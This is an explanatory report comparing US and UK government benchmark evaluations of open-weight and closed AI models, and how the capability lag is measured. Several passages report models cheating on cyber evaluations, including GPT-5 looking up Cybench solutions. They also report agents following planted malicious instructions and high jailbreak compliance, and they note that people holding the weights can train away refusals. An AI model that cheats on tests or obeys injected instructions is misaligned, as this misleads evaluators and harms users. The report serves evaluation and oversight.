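# Government evaluations of open-weight and closed AI models: how the capability gap is measured and how to read it

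## Open-weight and closed models, and the government bodies that test them

Developers release AI language models in two forms. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's services, such as a chat application. Closed models have generally been more capable. Since September 2025, government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom have published tests of how far open-weight models trail the frontier, which is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date.

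Their two best-known results seem to conflict. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, was about 8 months behind the frontier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported a lag of 4 to 7 months, which had narrowed since 2025. V4 Pro was also one of the two models used for the British figure, so the choice of open-weight model cannot fully explain the difference.

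Much of the difference comes from subject matter. CAISI's 8-month figure combines five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), while UK AISI tested only cyber skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports overall and cyber results separately for an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed like OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. On cyber tasks it performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months. UK AISI's shorter cyber tasks also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. However, this agreement covers only one model in one field, and the two bodies differ in their assignments, their methods and what they compare.

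### What changes when the weights are public

The developer of a closed model can add system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, and bans on particular users. It can also withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that all these measures require control over access, which the developer gives up when it publishes the weights. The remaining safeguards are those trained into the model, chiefly a tendency to decline harmful requests, and people who hold the weights can often train that tendency away. CAISI likewise cautions that its own safeguard tests measure how easily a user can get round a model's refusals by prompting alone, which is only a lower bound on how easily someone can misuse a model they host themselves.

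The developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release, because users copy it to private machines that nobody monitors and pass it on. If the developer later discovers a dangerous capability, it can publish a safer version, but the old one stays in circulation. UK AISI therefore treats the release of an open-weight model with strong cyber capabilities as a persistent and irreversible risk. This is why it wants to know how soon such a model is likely to follow closed models with similar capabilities.

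The same loss of control makes these models attractive. A hospital or a ministry can run one on its own machines without sending data to a supplier. The supplier cannot alter or discontinue a model that a user depends on. Some safety research also needs access to the weights, and UK AISI says this is true of part of its own work.

### The terms of a test

Both bodies measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of marking. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a benchmark as "essentially a standardized test for AI". One example is CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles that CAISI drew from a university training platform.

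Models learn from enormous collections of text. If a public benchmark's tasks or answers are in that text, a high score may reflect memory more than skill, a problem known as contamination. The usual remedy is a held-out benchmark, which the tester keeps private so that no model can have trained on it. One example is CAISI's PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. CAISI has not published the tasks. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which develops benchmarks in partnership with CAISI, gave FedScoop the same reason for governments to have their own tests, saying that models "overfit" to the ones in wide circulation.

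Many of the tasks need a long series of actions, which a model cannot carry out on its own. An agent scaffold is a program that runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. CAISI uses a simple one, the ReAct agent included in UK AISI's testing toolkit, Inspect. Each step uses tokens, the words and parts of words that models read and write, so testers also set a token budget, which limits how many tokens the model may process in one attempt. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its shorter cyber tasks.

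Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance. It can be as simple as changing the wording of a prompt. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics problems were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer.

### CAISI: origin, mandate and a new name

The US body began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the new center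 would emphasize the potential of commercial AI and continue work on safety and vulnerabilities.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out CAISI's mandate. CAISI is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. The lag figures are part of this comparative work. CAISI must also look for backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems.

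A month later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which contains two separate instructions on the subject. One, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directs CAISI to research frontier models from the People's Republic of China and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and their censorship. These evaluations concern what the models write about politics, so a highly capable model could do badly on them. The other instruction, in a separate chapter on national security, is to compare capabilities, and it largely repeats the June mandate. The White House already assumes a lag there, reasoning that because America leads, the risks in American models are likely to preview what adversaries will soon possess.

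The plan also calls for a "supportive environment for open models" and leaves the decision to release to the developer. CAISI thus measures the lag for a government that wants American open-weight models to become global standards and regards Chinese ones as a rival's product. Any effect of this position on CAISI's results would come through its choice of benchmarks. The position does show in CAISI's vocabulary, which sorts models by country and uses "PRC model" for any model from a developer based in China.

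In autumn 2026 the center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows an executive order from late September that directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. For now, the order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one. The center's mandate has hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as the June 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". This report uses "CAISI" for the center under both names, since the evaluations it covers all appeared under the earlier one.

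The center's circumstances have changed more than its tasks. An Associated Press story of November 2026, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, described a body that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director lost the post within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The story's claim that center officials report informally to a White House office comes only from two unnamed former officials, but if true, it would matter for the independence of future evaluations. On 24 November the center released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so it still issues guidance on how to test, though this is different from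 publishing results on particular models.

### UK AISI, and what both bodies can get at

UK AISI has tracked the cyber capabilities of frontier models since 2023. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes its remit as testing leading systems before and after release, finding weaknesses in their safeguards and showing where they may create security risks. The institute's work covers several fields, including cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and influence on people. It shares the results with developers, who use them to strengthen safeguards, and with national security partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre. The factsheet does not list judging which country is ahead as part of this remit, and UK AISI's July analysis likewise sorts models by whether the public can download them rather than by nationality.

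Testers don't need permission to run open-weight models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. The developer of a closed model decides what a tester may see, and CAISI gets more access than an ordinary customer. For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, it used versions of three closed models (Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) with the system-level safeguards switched off, so that blocked requests would not lower the scores. CAISI presumably has this access because of its voluntary agreements. The public versions have those safeguards on, so an outside researcher who repeats the test through the public service may get a lower score for the closed model and therefore a smaller gap.

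The two bodies also work together, and NIST lists a joint evaluation among its news.

### Points, odds and months

Even when testers agree on the results, they can state the gap between two models in at least three ways. Suppose a closed developer and an open-weight developer each release a model in January, and both models take the same 100-task benchmark. The closed model solves 80 tasks and the open-weight model solves 60. A year later each developer releases a successor, and the closed model solves 98 tasks and the open-weight model solves 90.

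| | First January | Second January |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model solves | 80% | 98% |
| Open-weight model solves | 60% | 90% |
| Gap in percentage points | 20 | 8 |
| Odds of success, closed model | 4 to 1 | 49 to 1 |
| Odds of success, open-weight model | 1.5 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Ratio of the odds | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Month in which a closed model first reached the open-weight score | previous July | previous July |
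| Lag | 6 months | 6 months |

The gap has shrunk by more than half in percentage points, doubled in odds (the number of tasks a model solves divided by the number it fails), and stayed the same in months.

All three figures are correct. Gaps in percentage points shrink near the top of the scale because the leading model has little room to improve: with 98 tasks solved, it can gain at most two more. Odds magnify differences near the top, where going from ten failures to two counts as a large improvement. The lag in months depends on how fast the closed models improved between the two Januaries, which the scores from those months don't show. If a closed model had reached 90% in March of that year instead of July, the second lag would be ten months and the other figures would be unchanged. A headline about a narrowing gap therefore means little until the reader knows the unit. CAISI's chart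 has odds on its vertical axis and time on its horizontal axis, so a reader can take two different gaps from it.

Five choices go into any figure of this sort, and the two bodies have made most of them differently.

The first choice is which models to compare. CAISI's chart compares the best American models with the best Chinese ones, while UK AISI compares closed models with open-weight ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro is in the trailing group in both comparisons. An open-weight model from an American company would be in the leading group in CAISI's comparison but in the trailing group in UK AISI's.

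The measured gap also depends on the choice of tasks. In CAISI's May results, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both solved 96% of the problems from one mathematics contest, but on PortBench the closed model, GPT-5.5, scored 78% and V4 Pro scored 44%. A suite with more mathematics would have produced a smaller gap.

The third choice is the test conditions, meaning the scaffold, token budget, safeguards and amount of elicitation. UK AISI made no special effort to elicit the best performance from the open-weight models, and it thinks its results probably understate those models' capabilities slightly.

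Fourth, the two bodies score models differently. UK AISI reports the average share of tasks that a model solves and, for long simulated attacks, the number of steps it completes. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to combine the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. All five domains count equally in that score.

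The last choice is how to convert a score into a time gap. UK AISI looks for an earlier closed model with comparable results and counts the months between the two release dates. CAISI does the same, matching V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5 as a close equivalent, and also fits trend lines through each country's leading models. The two methods can give different answers because a model's score often falls between those of two earlier closed models. The tester must then either pick the nearer model or read a date off a trend line.

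## What the US evaluations found, from September 2025 to May 2026

CAISI published three broad evaluations of Chinese open-weight models in this period. The first covered several DeepSeek models, the second covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and the third covered DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only the V4 Pro evaluation stated a lag in months, while the other two compared scores. In all three, the Chinese models came close to the American ones on most exam-style questions and did much worse on hacking tasks. In software engineering, the size of the gap depended heavily on the benchmark.

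### DeepSeek's models, September 2025

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Because gpt-oss is also open-weight, the evaluation compared Chinese models with American ones, not open-weight models with closed ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using a supplier's online service.

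In December, CAISI published scores for most of these models on eight of the performance benchmarks, along with scores for Kimi K2 Thinking. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved. The last column is the difference, in percentage points, between the best American score and V3.1's.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
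| Cyber | CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| Cyber | Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 54.8 | 11.9 |
| Science and knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 1.2 |
| Science and knowledge | MMMLU | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.7 | 82.2 | 5.5 |
| Science and knowledge | GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 79.3 | 7.6 |
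| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 86.2 | 5.6 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 77.6 | 14.3 |

The model works as an agent in the cyber and software tests. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. In CVE-Bench, the model attacks software with publicly catalogued flaws. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a code repository and a description of a real bug to fix. The other five tests ask questions with definite answers. MMLU-Pro and MMMLU cover academic subjects, with MMMLU doing so in many languages, and GPQA covers graduate-level science. SMT 2025 and OTIS-AIME 2025 cover advanced high-school mathematics.

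V3.1 trailed the best American model on all eight benchmarks, by margins of 1 point on MMLU-Pro to 34 on Cybench. Ticong adds that the evaluators found its accuracy uneven on complex, multi-step tasks, where it more often produced incomplete or faulty code. Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His conclusion fits the cyber results but has little support from the knowledge results.

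NIST summarised the gap in software engineering and cyber by saying that the best US model "solves over 20% more tasks". This is a relative difference, which a reader could easily mistake for percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks than V3.1, but the gap was only 12 percentage points. By the same relative measure, the best US model solved over 80% more tasks on each of the cyber benchmarks.

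DeepSeek was also improving fastest on the agent tasks, so the large gap in September did not mean its progress had stalled. Between R1, released in January 2025, and V3.1, its score rose from 17% to 40% on Cybench and from 25% to 55% on SWE-bench Verified. On MMLU-Pro, where there was little left to gain, it rose from 87.5% to 89%.

Much of the American lead came from the closed models. V3.1 scored higher than gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, on six of the eight benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where it led by 12 points. The other two were cyber benchmarks, where gpt-oss led by 5.5 and 9.5 points.

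Two of the larger gaps rest on few tasks. OTIS-AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 14 points amount to about four of them. Cybench has 40 tasks. CAISI examined transcripts of Cybench runs and found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the solution online, which is not what the test was meant to measure. It found no such case for R1 or R1-0528. Three tasks are worth at most 7.5 points, so even if all three counted in full towards GPT-5's 73.5%, removing them would still leave a gap of at least 26 points.

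CAISI reported security and censorship separately from capability, so these results don't affect the scores in the table. According to NIST, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than agents built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. With a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's refusals), R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

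### Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model up to that date. CAISI tested it on the eight benchmarks above. The gap in the next table is again the best American score minus the Chinese model's score, in points, so a minus sign means Kimi K2 Thinking was ahead.

| Domain | Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | Gain over V3.1 | Gap to best US model |
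|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CVE-Bench | 50.5 | 13.8 | 16.2 |
| Cyber | Cybench | 40.0 | 0.0 | 33.5 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 56.2 | 1.4 | 10.5 |
| Science and knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Science and knowledge | MMMLU | 83.2 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Science and knowledge | GPQA | 83.8 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 93.1 | 6.9 | −1.3 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 84.3 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

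On the knowledge tests, Kimi K2 Thinking was within 5 points of the best American model. It had the highest score on the SMT 2025 mathematics test, but its 1.3-point lead is equivalent to less than one of the test's 58 problems. It remained far behind in cybersecurity and about 10 points behind in software engineering.

CAISI called the model "only a modest improvement" on V3.1 across all domains, "in particular cyber and mathematical reasoning", but the scores are more mixed. On Cybench the model did not improve on V3.1, so gpt-oss was still the best open-weight model there and the gap did not change between the two evaluations. On CVE-Bench it gained 14 points, more than on any other test, and the gap halved. It gained about 7 points on each of the mathematics tests.

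The American models in this comparison were no longer new, and CAISI described GPT-5 and Opus 4 as older models. Opus 4, released in May 2025, still scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking on CVE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, so Kimi K2 Thinking was more than five months behind on those two tests. CAISI did not convert the results into months, combine them into one score, or publish error margins. The gaps would presumably have been larger against the newest closed models of December.

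Censorship again varied independently of capability. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528's, and 7% in English. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September, so these percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones. In the month after Kimi K2 Thinking's release, people downloaded it from Hugging Face less than 5% as often as they had downloaded gpt-oss in its first month.

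### DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. By then it had changed many of its benchmarks. It replaced Cybench and CVE-Bench with CTF-Archive-Diamond, the set of 285 hacking puzzles. In software engineering, it added PortBench, the private test of rewriting programs in another language, alongside SWE-bench Verified. It also added a fifth domain, abstract reasoning, measured only by ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the model has to work out the rule from a few examples. Another new benchmark was FrontierScience, which contains olympiad problems and research-style questions. CAISI had already described PUMaC 2024, a third mathematics contest, in its 2025 report on DeepSeek.

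All models ran at their highest or near-highest reasoning setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. The table shows CAISI's results and adds a column for the gap in points between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) | 39 |
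| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 7 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | 34 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | 5 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% | 3 |
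| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | 3 |
| All | Capability score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 | 460 |

CAISI attached notes to three of the rows. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because the system prompt, scaffold and token budget differ. Its ARC-AGI-2 scores are plain averages over the tasks, so they are not comparable with the benchmark's official scores, which are calculated differently. "Semi-private" means a few outside parties may have seen the tasks, though CAISI still counts the set as held-out.

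The last note matters most because it concerns the largest gap in the table, which is also the only cyber result. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only a subset of the CTF-Archive-Diamond puzzles and used its statistical model to estimate the 32% score for the whole set. It gave neither the size of the subset nor a margin of error. This result therefore rests on less evidence than the others in the table.

For PortBench, CAISI runs hidden test cases on each rewritten program and reports the highest share that the program passes, rather than the share of programs finished. V4 Pro's 44% could therefore come from many half-working programs or from a mixture of good and useless ones.

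V4 Pro's gap to GPT-5.5 was between 0 and 7 points on six of the nine benchmarks, and between 33 and 39 on the other three. The benchmarks split the same way against Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests, and was within 5 points of it on GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

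The table includes GPT-5.4 mini, a small and inexpensive model, because CAISI used it to compare costs. V4 Pro matched or slightly beat it on every benchmark for which both have a result. Their capability scores are also close, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is much larger, at 460 points, which on CAISI's scale means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task.

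### What went into the eight-month figure

CAISI placed V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, but the table does not include GPT-5. Four of the benchmarks also appear in the December evaluation, which gives scores for GPT-5. V4 Pro scored higher on all four: 74% against 63% on SWE-bench Verified, 90% against 87% on GPQA, 96% against 92% on SMT 2025, and 97% against 92% on OTIS-AIME 2025. CAISI may have retested GPT-5 under newer conditions. If it did not, V4 Pro must have scored lower than GPT-5 on other benchmarks for the two to come out level.

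The most likely candidates are the three tests on which V4 Pro trailed so far behind GPT-5.5. They count heavily because the five domains have equal weight, however many benchmarks each contains. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract-reasoning test that CAISI names, so it may account for a fifth of the score, as much as the three mathematics contests together. V4 Pro would therefore be less than eight months behind the frontier for someone who cares mainly about mathematics or science questions, but it may well be further behind for someone who needs an agent to rewrite programs.

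The table also shows only nine of the 16 benchmarks used for the capability scores, so a reader cannot recalculate the scores from it. CAISI's May evaluation does not list the other seven. CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 names six older benchmarks that enter the overall score: Cybench, CVE-Bench, Breakpoint (a software test), MMLU-Pro, MMMLU and Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of difficult academic questions). If the May chart drew on the same six, one benchmark is still unnamed.

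V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, which implies a lag of about two months, much shorter than CAISI's estimate. CAISI had committed to its benchmark suite before it saw the results.

### Where the gaps are large

Across the three evaluations, the Chinese models scored close to the US models on questions with a short, definite answer. They trailed by 30 points or more on most of the hacking tests, on PortBench and on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. There are at least three possible explanations, but each fits poorly with the results on one or two of the benchmarks.

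Agent tasks may be harder for these models, but that would explain only some of the results. An early mistake in a long task can spoil everything that follows, whereas an exam question requires one answer. This would explain the results on the cyber tests and PortBench. But V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is also an agent task, and by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, which is not among the tests that CAISI ran with an agent scaffold.

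Some other gaps are small because both models scored close to the maximum. GPT-5.5 scored at least 96% on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics contests, and V4 Pro scored at least 90%. The effect grew over time on OTIS-AIME 2025, where the gap to the best American model in each evaluation fell from 14 points for V3.1 to 8 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 3 for V4 Pro, when GPT-5.5 solved every problem. On FrontierScience, GPT-5.5 missed a fifth of the questions, which left room for a larger gap, but V4 Pro was only 5 points behind. V4 Pro therefore seems to have been nearly as good as GPT-5.5, at least on science questions.

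Contamination may also have raised the Chinese models' scores on public tests. The gap exceeded 30 points on both benchmarks that CAISI describes as held-out and uncontaminated, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CTF-Archive-Diamond fits this explanation less well, because CAISI calls it public and V4 Pro's estimated score was further behind there than on any other benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified and PortBench are the closest to a controlled comparison, because both give an agent software tasks. The gap was 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 34 on PortBench, which is private. Contamination could explain the difference, but the tests also differ in task (repairing a known fault versus rewriting a whole program), scoring and token budget. CAISI's tables include too few benchmarks to show how much each of these contributed.

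CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 repeated eight of the nine tests and added margins of error for most of the results. The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on FrontierScience was 5.5 points, with a margin of about 3 points on each score, so it could be due to chance. The gap on PortBench was 34 points, too large for the margins of 5.4 and 2.6 points to explain.

GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern against a stronger set of closed models. It was within about 4 points of the best of them on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics contests, but trailed by 38 points on PortBench, 31 on CTF-Archive-Diamond and 36 on ExploitBench, a new test in which the model must turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap was 14 points, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached 90%. Scores on that benchmark therefore still had room to rise in May,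 when the gap was 7 points.

The July results also show how much a lag in months can depend on which benchmarks are used. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro differed by at most about 2 points on seven of the eight benchmarks they shared. On the eighth, CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, released that December. GLM-5.2's better cyber result could explain part of this, but CAISI had also changed the tests. The July assessment includes ExploitBench and lists no abstract-reasoning benchmark. Without an ARC-AGI-2 score for GLM-5.2, the drop in the lag from eight months to six is weak evidence that Chinese models were catching up overall.

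On 24 November 2026, NIST's home page for CAISI still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its latest evaluation of a particular model. CAISI has also tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with UK AISI, but only on cyber tasks and safeguards, and found that it performed better than GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks.

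## What the UK and joint UK–US cyber evaluations found in 2026

UK AISI's first public estimate of the lag, in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, used other organisations' data and put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in general capability. The four-month figure comes from eight benchmarks in the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. These benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, reasoning and multilingual work. The eight-month figure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that rates models by time horizon, meaning the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. METR's tasks include software, machine-learning and cyber work. For both figures, UK AISI counted the months between the release of a closed frontier model and the release of the first open model to equal or beat it.

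UK AISI offered two possible reasons for the difference. Developers of the leading models may tune them more heavily for well-known benchmarks like those in the index, or open models may struggle more than closed ones with long agent tasks. The split between exam questions and hacking tasks in CAISI's results from the same months fits either explanation.

The trends report also left it unclear whether open models were catching up. The gap had narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, but after that its size depended on the benchmark. UK AISI called the eight-month figure an upper bound and said it was working on more exact estimates. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, said in June 2026 that open models might be only five to seven months behind. UK AISI first published an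 estimate from its own tests in the July 2026 study.

### Seventy short tasks, July 2026

UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out. It ran both on what it calls narrow cyber tasks, which each test one kind of skill, such as finding flaws in software, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking web applications, or cryptography.

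UK AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 tasks in the comparison, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its score was its average success rate.

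GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the strongest closed models four months earlier. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Six in ten of the 70 tasks are in the two easier levels, so an overall average could hide a large gap on the hardest ones. UK AISI says that GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four levels, which largely addresses this concern. But the expert level has only eight tasks, each worth 12.5 percentage points, so the match is least certain for the skills a serious attacker would need most. UK AISI does not say that V4 Pro also matched them at every level, and it does not define how close two models must be to count as comparable.

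UK AISI took the 70 tasks from a suite of 96 so that it could compare new models with older ones. When it also ran the models on the full suite with 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still paired with the same closed models. The gaps of four and five months therefore don't seem to depend on the smaller token budget or on which tasks UK AISI left out.

Cheating is harder to rule out. In the same month, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. CAISI had earlier caught GPT-5 looking up Cybench solutions. The July study does not report whether its scores include such runs, or whether open-weight and closed models cheat at different rates. Cheating would distort the lag only if those rates differ.

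### "The Last Ones"

The narrow tasks show whether a model has particular skills, but an attack on a company's network requires many of them in the right order. UK AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. The one it reports in most detail, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help. UK AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and recorded the average number of steps it completed.

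Both open-weight models did worse here than on the narrow tasks, relative to the closed models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | Level with Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| "The Last Ones" | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

V4 Pro's result on the cyber range is outside the headline gap of 4 to 7 months. Sonnet 4.5 was 7 months older than V4 Pro and was not at the cyber frontier even at its release. If V4 Pro could not match it, V4 Pro was more than 7 months behind the frontier on this test. The upper end of the headline gap is GLM-5.2's result, so the headline describes the best open-weight model on both tests, but V4 Pro only on the short tasks.

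GLM-5.2's runs also show how a chain of steps can exaggerate a difference between models. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, where it stalled while Opus 4.6 continued. On a cyber range, one obstacle can keep a model from all later steps, and a model that learns to pass it may gain many steps at once.

UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. Its other ranges gave broadly similar results, but it has not published the open-weight models' scores on them. The number of steps a model completes also doesn't show why it stopped. It may have lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters to defenders because a better agent scaffold or a human operator might make up for weak planning, while a missing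 skill would probably require a better model.

The gap to July's best closed models was much larger than the comparison with Opus 4.5 suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the range, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

### The evidence that the lag narrowed

UK AISI says the lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This earlier figure comes from its unpublished internal tests. The July study describes those tests as similar to the new ones but does not name the models or give their scores, so outsiders can't check how much the lag changed.

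The evidence that the gap has narrowed is strongest on the short tasks, where the new lags of four and five months both fall below the old range. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months is within the old range, and V4 Pro's may be too. UK AISI does not say whether the 2025 figure included cyber ranges. Its published estimates changed little, from four to eight months in December 2025 to four to seven in July 2026, but they are no better guide to the trend in cyber skills because the first concerned general capability.

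The measured gap also depends on the date chosen. Both open-weight models matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability UK AISI had seen since it began testing. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match the April models between August and November 2026.

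### Kimi K3, July 2026

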